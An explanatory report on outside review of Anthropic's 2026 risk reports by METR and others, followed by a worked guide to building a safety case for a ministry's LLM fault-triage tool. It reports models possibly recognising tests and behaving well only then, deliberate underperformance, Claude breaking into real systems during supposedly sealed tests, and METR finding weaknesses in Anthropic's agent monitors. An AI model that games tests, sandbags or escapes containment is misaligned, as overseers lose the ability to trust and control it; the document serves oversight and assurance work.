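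Anthropic published its third-quarter report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims, two of which are divided into smaller ones.

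One of Anthropic's claims is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, without the company knowing, is "very unlikely". The company offers four lines of support. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment, which examines the models themselves, each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Its experience with deliberately adversarial training and its examination of how it trained these particular models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

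Whether four moderate reasons add up to one strong one depends on how separate they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Starting from even odds, and treating the four lines as independent, the combined odds are:

1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/36

That is a probability of about 3%. Suppose the evidence from earlier models and the alignment assessment both came from tests that the models could recognise, and the models behaved well because they did. Neither would then count as evidence, and the other two lines of evidence would leave odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much a shared weakness could change the result.

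Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that its models may notice tests more often than it believes. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the models might also underperform on purpose to appear less dangerous. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Regulators caught the company by measuring cars on the road, but a model may be able to tell that it is being watched in ordinary use too.

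The report includes some evidence against Anthropic. It disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon had not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors. Readers would probably not have learned this any other way. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This review may have caught mistakes in the argument, but it is hardly independent, since Anthropic was assessing Claude models.

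### METR's review of October 2026

METR, a non-profit, tests advanced AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the August report, which included passages the public could not read. The reviewers did not have the wider access to staff and data that METR later received, and they called their review "relatively lightweight".

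The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

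The two organisations therefore gave the same rating for different reasons, and those reasons determine whether the rating will hold for later models. If good training made the July models safe, a stronger model trained the same way might be safe too, but if limited ability made them safe, the next model could lose that protection. An official who read only that METR had agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference and might rely on the rating for a later version.

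METR had previously accepted a developer's conclusion while criticizing the argument for it. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests supported that conclusion, as did the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

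Those tests gave METR some technical independence. A reviewer with no other evidence would have had to accept the survey or reject a conclusion that was probably correct. METR also published two versions of that review. The first assessed the report as METR originally received it, and the second allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections. METR recommended the first. Readers could therefore see what errors the report contained before anyone outside the company checked it.

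### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

METR's next assessment was much more detailed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff used Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each model helps to build the next, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can test for them. METR saw training measurements, computing power figures, test results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and it interviewed employees.

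METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought help from AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. But the estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. METR's researchers also disagreed with each other about parts of the analysis.

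Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR responded by listing which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned, in a passage translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should for such an important question.

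Alongside the assessment, METR reviewed the August report's account of the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic's policy sets for AI-accelerated research, and that the report had understated the acceleration.

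On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing does not prove that METR changed the company's mind. Anthropic wrote the threshold, had revised it since the previous report, and decides when it has been met. A contractor that rates its own hazards under the American risk matrix has similar power, although a government official has to sign for the result.

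### Who pays, who grants access and who publishes

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses. According to its list of updates, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The companies give METR free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research. Its income therefore does not depend on pleasing Anthropic, but much of its work would be impossible if developers stopped co-operating.

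The terms have improved during 2026, at least on paper.

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing |
| Research assessment, November | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted much of the key evidence |
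| Continuing access, announced in October | Systems and documents roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff see them | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review based on its own report, but it redacted a great deal from the assessment based on its internal data. With greater access, METR could therefore form a better-informed opinion, but everyone else could see less of the evidence for it.

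Under the continuing arrangement, six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that carries out narrow reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

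A rule requiring a company's permission to publish can bias the public record even if the company never withholds permission, because readers don't know what they would otherwise have seen. A right to withdraw quietly can also bias the record. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its terms let companies withdraw silently. All four stayed, but under such terms the public might never learn that a developer had withdrawn after seeing an unwelcome draft.

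Anthropic compares its new arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But those inspectors have a legal right to be there, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and banks have many more inspectors. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents. METR could not easily send more people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers.

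Even a small team can find problems the company has missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and another organisation later did the same at OpenAI.

An outsider's request for records can lead a developer to find incidents that its own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real computer systems three times during security tests that the company believed were sealed off from the internet. Anthropic had found those cases by searching about 141,000 records. In August, while assembling records that METR had requested, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million records, that found no other incidents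 as serious.

METR can tell the public that a risk report is inadequate, but it has no equivalent of the "red card" in British defence, because Anthropic does not need its agreement before using or releasing anything. The company's executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors, make those decisions. The trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report appeared, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

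### Why developers limit access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two main reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Both reasons are reasonable. A precise description of how someone got past a biological safeguard is close to instructions for doing it again, and every competitor would want a method that doubles the speed of research.

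Sharing a developer's secrets with outside reviewers also adds a security risk, because each organisation that holds them is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) for publishing much more evidence about AI risk. She says developers' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and the science is too young to have settled standards for auditors to apply. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in faster progress could judge the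 risk for themselves, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly to the companies.

Her argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards. If a monitoring system missed a certain kind of misbehaviour, other developers need to know, and the company loses little commercially by telling them once it has fixed the fault. The argument is harder to make for evidence about the pace of research, because figures that would let the public judge the danger could also help a rival go faster. A government buyer, unlike the public, can ask to read the redacted passages under a non-disclosure agreement, as defence auditors often do with restricted data.

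### Government testers, paid auditors and proposed laws

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers. It has public funding and can draw on official expertise about weapons and cyberattacks that a charity may not have. It reported an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, which shows that it does not just repeat what a developer tells it. But the agreements are voluntary, and the institute cannot block a release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also a voluntary pledge, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised to work with independent evaluators.

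The European Union goes further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to having qualified outside evaluators test their most powerful models. A company can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while organisations such as METR cannot hire enough people. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act lets the European Commission conduct its own evaluation of a model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

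Private auditors could do more of the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits with secure access to non-public information and graded levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief check from continuous verification. Such grades would have helped anyone who assumed that METR's October and November reviews were equally thorough. Paid auditors could grow faster than a charity, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace it with a more lenient one.

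Members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which is law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

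| Arrangement | Who opens the door | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The developer | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer, by agreement | No |
| EU code and AI Act | The developer appoints evaluators, and the Commission has legal powers | Yes, by order of the Commission |
| Private auditor | The developer, by contract | Only if a regulator or buyer insists |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | The law | Yes, before release |
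| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | The law, with evaluators inside the company | Yes |

Requiring approval before release would put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he argued in June 2026 for a government power to block releases. But Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seemed to set an enormously high bar for using that power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports their exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

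A check at release also comes too late for some risks. The August report covered an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, and a model that speeds up research or has access to the company's own systems could do harm without ever being released. In its June progress report, METR (2026) favours regular assessments of a whole company over one-off checks of each new model. Resident evaluators would suit that approach better than an office that waits for applications.

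Either kind of regulator would need people who can challenge a developer's engineers. The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX but too few engineers to use that power well. A new AI regulator would recruit from the same small group of specialists as METR and the developers.

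## Dividing the safety case for an AI system bought from its developer

A ministry that wants a model to sort its army's workshop reports needs its own safety case, because METR and the government testers do not check whether a model can do that job. The ministry has to collect the evidence from several companies, each of which has only part of it.

Suppose a defence ministry receives 20,000 reports of vehicle faults a year. About 400 describe urgent faults, such as a leaking brake line or a cracked steering arm. Mechanics can read 2,000 reports on the day they arrive and the rest within a week. The ministry hires an integrator, a company that builds a developer's model into a product for a particular buyer. The integrator's tool sends each report to a commercial language model, which scores its urgency, and the tool puts the top 10% on a same-day list. The tool misses an urgent fault if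 it leaves the report off that list.

### Who has the evidence for each claim

The top-level claim is that vehicles remain acceptably safe when workshops use the tool to order their queue. The table splits this claim into smaller ones and assigns each to whoever holds the evidence for it.

| Claim | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses fewer than 1% of urgent faults | Results on past reports, checked against what mechanics later found | Ministry |
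| The model in use is the one the ministry tested | Version records and the integrator's logs | Developer and integrator |
| The model's known weaknesses do not matter for this job | The developer's test results and the integrator's trials of the product | Developer and integrator |
| Every report reaches the model complete and returns with a score | Tests of the software around the model | Integrator |
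| New reports resemble those in the test | Records of vehicle types, depots and wording | Ministry |
| Mechanics read every other report within a week | Workshop records | Ministry |
| Workshops can carry on if the tool fails | Alarm tests and practice runs | Integrator and ministry |
| The remaining risk is ALARP and tolerable | All of the above | Ministry's accountable person |

The ministry holds more of the evidence than an official might expect when buying a system, and its claim that mechanics read every report may matter most. At a 1% miss rate, the tool misses four urgent faults a year. Suppose a vehicle driven with an urgent fault has a 1 in 200 chance of a serious accident each week. If mechanics find the missed faults after a week, the expected number of accidents is 0.02 a year. If they come to trust the tool's list and stop reading the other reports, and the vehicles wait an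 average of 13 weeks for their next service, the expected number rises to 0.26. Halving the model's miss rate would prevent only 0.01 accidents a year if mechanics still found the missed faults after a week. An official with a limited budget should therefore check that mechanics still read every report before paying for a better model.

### Testing on 300 urgent faults

The method that gave 3,000 test reports for a miss rate of one in 1,000 also works here. If the tool misses none of *n* independent urgent reports, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 urgent reports with no misses. Non-urgent reports do not count towards the 300, but they show whether the list stays short enough to be useful.

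The test cases should come from the ministry's own records, because a developer's test on civilian garage reports would not contain army abbreviations or army vehicles. Collecting 300 new urgent faults would take nine months at 400 a year, so the ministry would probably use its archive. It should also check for repeated reports of the same problem, because it learns little more from fifty reports about one bad batch of brake hoses than from one.

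A tool that misses 0.5% of urgent faults, half the rate the ministry allows, has only a 22% chance of getting all 300 cases right. At 0.1% the chance is 74%. The ministry could allow one miss if it used about 475 cases. It should not let the integrator keep submitting new versions until one passes. If ten versions each miss 1% of urgent faults and each faces a fresh set of 300 cases, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

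A good overall result can also include poor performance on one type of vehicle. If a rare recovery vehicle accounts for only 20 of the test cases, the upper bound on the tool's error rate for that vehicle is about 14% even if it gets all 20 right. The ministry could keep that vehicle's reports out of the tool and have a mechanic read all of them.

Somebody also has to decide which faults were urgent, and two mechanics reading the same report may disagree. The workshop's findings from opening up the vehicle are better evidence than either opinion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this lack of a fixed right answer as a common difficulty with AI, and notes that assessors often resort to showing that a system is no worse than what it replaces. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts such comparisons in its AI directive. For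 the fault tool, the ministry could check how many of the same 300 faults its staff had dealt with on the day they arrived. But Lee and colleagues warn that the old method may never have been formally certified, so matching it is weak evidence of safety.

### When an integrator stands in between

In an ordinary defence contract, the integrator would be the prime contractor and would answer for its suppliers. It could inspect their work, as a truck company can by sending an auditor to the factory that makes its valves. But an integrator that buys access to a general-purpose model on standard terms is one of thousands of customers, and may know little more about the model than the ministry does. Research by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University cyber security centre GCSCC (2026) found that organisations increasingly rely on models and other components they don't control,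 which makes the origins of these components hard to trace.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user at the end of a supply chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise from a combination of parts and appear only in use.

The fault tool could easily fail because of how its parts work together. Suppose the model accepts a limited amount of text, and the developer states the limit. To give the model context, the integrator's software puts each vehicle's service history before the new report and cuts off whatever does not fit. One depot looks after the oldest trucks, which have the longest histories, so for those trucks the software cuts off the description of the fault. Neither the developer's tests of the model nor the integrator's tests on newer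 trucks would reveal this. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that current evaluations examine either the underlying model or the finished application and miss the components in between. The integrator is best placed to test those components, but needs the ministry to hand over its longest and messiest records.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a buyer does not become responsible for layers of a system it cannot control just because it is recorded as the system's owner. By these tests, the integrator is responsible for the lost text, and the developer would be responsible for an unannounced change to the model.

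This is fair, but it could leave the ministry with nobody to hold to account, since it may have no contract with the developer and the integrator could deny responsibility for the model. It would be better for the integrator to answer to the ministry for the whole tool, including its choice of model. If a developer's terms are too risky, the integrator can raise its price or choose another model. In its part of the safety case, the integrator should mark every claim it took from the developer on trust, so that the accountable official knows which claims nobody has checked.

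The parties also have to avoid gaps in the case, which are a weakness of the separate cases that English hospitals and their software suppliers write. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, recommend that supplier and customer write the case together. They interviewed 28 people and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives, and found that government often understood a product less well than its supplier did, that suppliers needed stronger incentives to be open, and that the two sides had no clear agreement on who should do which checks. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a matrix that sets out each party's role at each stage of a system's life. Its trial covered only two tools, a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, so there is still little evidence that it works.

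A matrix cannot make a developer take part. A British government summary of the Powell and Oswald method, The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, acknowledges that the method depends on suppliers, who may not want to share everything they know.

### What the developer could supply

The most useful document a developer could provide is a safety case for the model as a component, which an integrator could build into its own safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens without one. They imagined a company that wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which work beside people. They then tried to reuse a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe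 harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of its own.

The robot company could not rely on the safety case. The case covered use inside Google and assumed Google's own staff and monitoring, but Barrett and colleagues point out that "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They took "severe" harm to mean more than $1 billion, while the robot company wanted to keep its losses below $10 million. The case also had unresolved objections. The exercise used a fictional buyer and a small team, and Barrett had led an earlier review that criticised the same safety case, but anyone can check the first two mismatches by comparing the claims.

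Barrett and colleagues want developers to state the conditions under which a model's safety claims hold, describe how it fails, and identify which version the test results apply to. Suppliers of components for cars, railways and industrial control systems already provide similar documents. For the fault tool, a few pages on text limits, unfamiliar abbreviations and how much small changes in wording affect the scores would be more useful than a long report on catastrophic risk.

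### Keeping the version that passed

Suppose the ministry needs eight weeks to review each version of the model, and the developer releases a new one every 12 weeks. If the old version becomes unavailable as soon as the new one arrives, workshops can use a reviewed version for only four weeks in every 12. For the other eight, they must either use an unreviewed version or go without the tool.

The ministry does not need to keep one version for ever. It needs the old one to stay available while it reviews the new one. With an overlap of *v* weeks, up to eight, the share of time during which a reviewed version can run is:

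(12 − 8 + *v*)/12

A four-week overlap covers eight of every 12 weeks, while an eight-week overlap covers all 12. The contract should allow an overlap of more than eight weeks, because reviews run late and the new version may fail.

Developers' standard notice periods for retiring a model vary. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants. Preview models may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models, after which requests to the old model fail. An eight-week review takes 56 of those days, leaving four to install the replacement and deal with anything the review found.

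Even six months' notice is short compared with a truck's service life. OpenAI is due to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after about 16 months. A truck that serves for 30 years would outlast 22 such models used one after another. An integrator cannot avoid this by training the model further on army reports, because OpenAI retires customised versions together with the base model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and a ministry should ask about this before it signs a contract.

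American policy, by contrast, favours rapid updates. The Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) wants its suppliers to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It argues in its memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument has some merit even for a workshop, since a newer model may miss fewer faults and the old one may have a security flaw, but an eight-week review would overrun the 30-day limit.

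A ministry can shorten the review by preparing for it. Once mechanics have labelled the 300 cases, a computer can run them through a new version in hours. The new version can then score live reports alongside the old one for four weeks without affecting the list. That period would include only about 30 urgent faults, too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but mechanics could read whichever of its roughly 1,500 reports the two versions rank very differently. Sending the test cases to an online model exposes them to the developer, so the contract has to forbid the developer from keeping them or training on them.

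### Do the assumptions behind design authority still hold?

Letting a contractor write most of a safety case makes sense only under certain assumptions, and whether they hold depends on what the ministry buys. It could buy a narrow tool that a specialist firm trained on fault reports, a general model accessed online, or an open-weight model, which the ministry can run on its own computers because the developer publishes the weights.

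| Assumption | Narrow tool | General model online | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone understands the design | Partly | Barely | Barely |
| Someone has specified the use | Yes | Only if the integrator or ministry does it | Only if the integrator or ministry does it |
| The buyer can control changes | Yes, by contract | Until the developer retires the version | Yes |
| The buyer has leverage | Usually | Little | Little, but it needs less |
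| Competent assessors are available | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |

Suppliers differ in how well they understand what they sell. A truck's designers can explain why a brake line runs where it does. A specialist firm can at least say which reports it trained its model on and what it left out. The developer of a general model knows how it trained the model but usually cannot trace a particular score back to a design decision. With an open-weight model, the ministry has the weights and can run any test it likes, but it may have nobody to ask about the training.

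**Use.** The specialist firm designed its tool for ranking faults. A general model isn't designed for one task, so the integrator has to limit it to one by restricting its inputs and outputs. If users can also ask the tool whether a truck is fit to drive, the safety case for ranking faults doesn't cover that use. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive requires the risk owner to have enough information about an existing model's assumptions, known errors and intended conditions to understand the risk before a team reuses it.

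Open weights have the clearest advantage in controlling changes to the model, because the weights stay the same until the ministry replaces them. But the ministry has to find and fix problems itself, and test again if the model moves to substantially different hardware or software.

An army may be the specialist firm's largest customer, but it is a small account for a developer with millions of users. The army's main leverage over that developer is the threat to leave, which is credible only if the integrator can connect another model and the ministry can retest quickly. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw a copy that has been downloaded, but it may have no contract with the ministry and therefore no duty to answer its questions.

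All three purchases need assessors who can judge the evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence had set no competency profiles for AI-specific jobs when it issued its directive. CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, reports that both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them are limited. Powell and Oswald add that approval boards may be reluctant to take final responsibility for a system that no single person understands. The ministry still has to find good assessors, even when open weights would let them test more thoroughly.

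For the fault tool, the narrow product satisfies the most assumptions. An open-weight model is a reasonable second choice for a ministry with its own engineers. The general online model may rank reports best, but its safety case depends most on a company the ministry cannot direct.

### Can existing standards cope?

Defence safety engineers can reasonably argue that they have always bought products they did not design. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, a winch maker describes how the winch can fail without knowing that it will lower a lifeboat, and an integrator may analyse another company's product. A contractor can use another industry's standard if it compares that standard with the ministry's requirements and explains how it will deal with any shortfall. These arrangements are not limited to mechanical products. The ministry also accepts that some systems can tolerate wrong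 answers from an AI component if the overall result is still safe.

Lee and colleagues argue that the analysis behind a safety case does not work for trained models. Engineers traditionally design a system to a specification, list how each part can fail, and expect the same input to give the same output. But developers discover much of what a large model can do only after training it, and its behaviour can change with the wording of a request. Its owner may also be unable to freeze the version, because another company controls the updates. Engineers can list the ways a winch fails, such as locking, slipping or breaking, but nobody can write a similar list for a language model, which might rank "brake pedal soft" correctly and "pedal goes to floor" near the bottom.

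This objection invalidates the failure analysis of the component, but not the division of responsibilities in the existing standards. The integrator should assume that the model could give any score to any report, and show that the surrounding system would limit the harm. The integrator can show this for the fault tool, because a wrong score only delays a report that a mechanic will still read. It could not do so for a model that decided by itself when to apply a truck's brakes, because a wrong decision could kill somebody before anyone could correct it.

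### Contract terms

The contract decides what a supplier must deliver and prove, as Goussac and Boulanin point out. (Their recommendations concern AI for military operations and leave out logistics, so a ministry that followed them to the letter could overlook a workshop tool.) For the fault tool, the ministry should ask for these terms:

- The contract names the exact model version and settings. The integrator changes neither without the ministry's written agreement, and keeps the old version available for at least 12 weeks after offering a new one.
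- The integrator says which models and other components it uses and where they run, both when it signs and whenever this materially changes, as CSIS recommends.
- The integrator obtains the developer's list of known failures and limits for that version, or states in the safety case that the developer refused.
- The ministry keeps the test cases, and each version gets one attempt at them.
- The integrator saves the inputs, scores and settings after any accident. Powell and Oswald recommend preserving a snapshot of the system when harm occurs, which for an online model requires the developer's help.
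- The ministry or an independent assessor can audit the integrator and make spot checks.
- The integrator documents its connections well enough for another company to replace the model.

CSIS also recommends paying for monitoring from the start, agreeing in advance what will prompt a decision to retrain a model, and naming the person who will make that decision. The ministry could set the threshold at three missed urgent faults in a calendar month. A tool that misses 1% of urgent faults would reach that threshold by chance about once in 17 years, while one that misses 5% would reach it about every four months. The named person should also be able to switch the tool off, after which workshops would go back to reading reports in the order they arrive.

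### When to decline

A ministry should refuse the purchase if a wrong answer could kill someone before a person or a simpler device could intervene, and the ministry lacks evidence strong enough to rule that out. It should also refuse if the integrator will not identify the model, or if the developer will not keep a version available for as long as a review takes. An open-weight model may solve the availability problem.

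The ministry can continue the project even if it is short of evidence. If it has only 50 past urgent faults and the tool catches them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. The ministry could collect more cases while running the tool without acting on its scores. If it has nobody who can judge the results, it should hire an assessor first, because otherwise the integrator would be assessing its own work.

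The ministry should also test a simple program that puts every report containing "brake", "steering" or "fuel leak" on the same-day list. This might catch most of the urgent faults. An engineer can read the whole program in a minute, and it will not change until someone edits it. If it does nearly as well as the model on the same 300 cases, the ministry should buy it instead.
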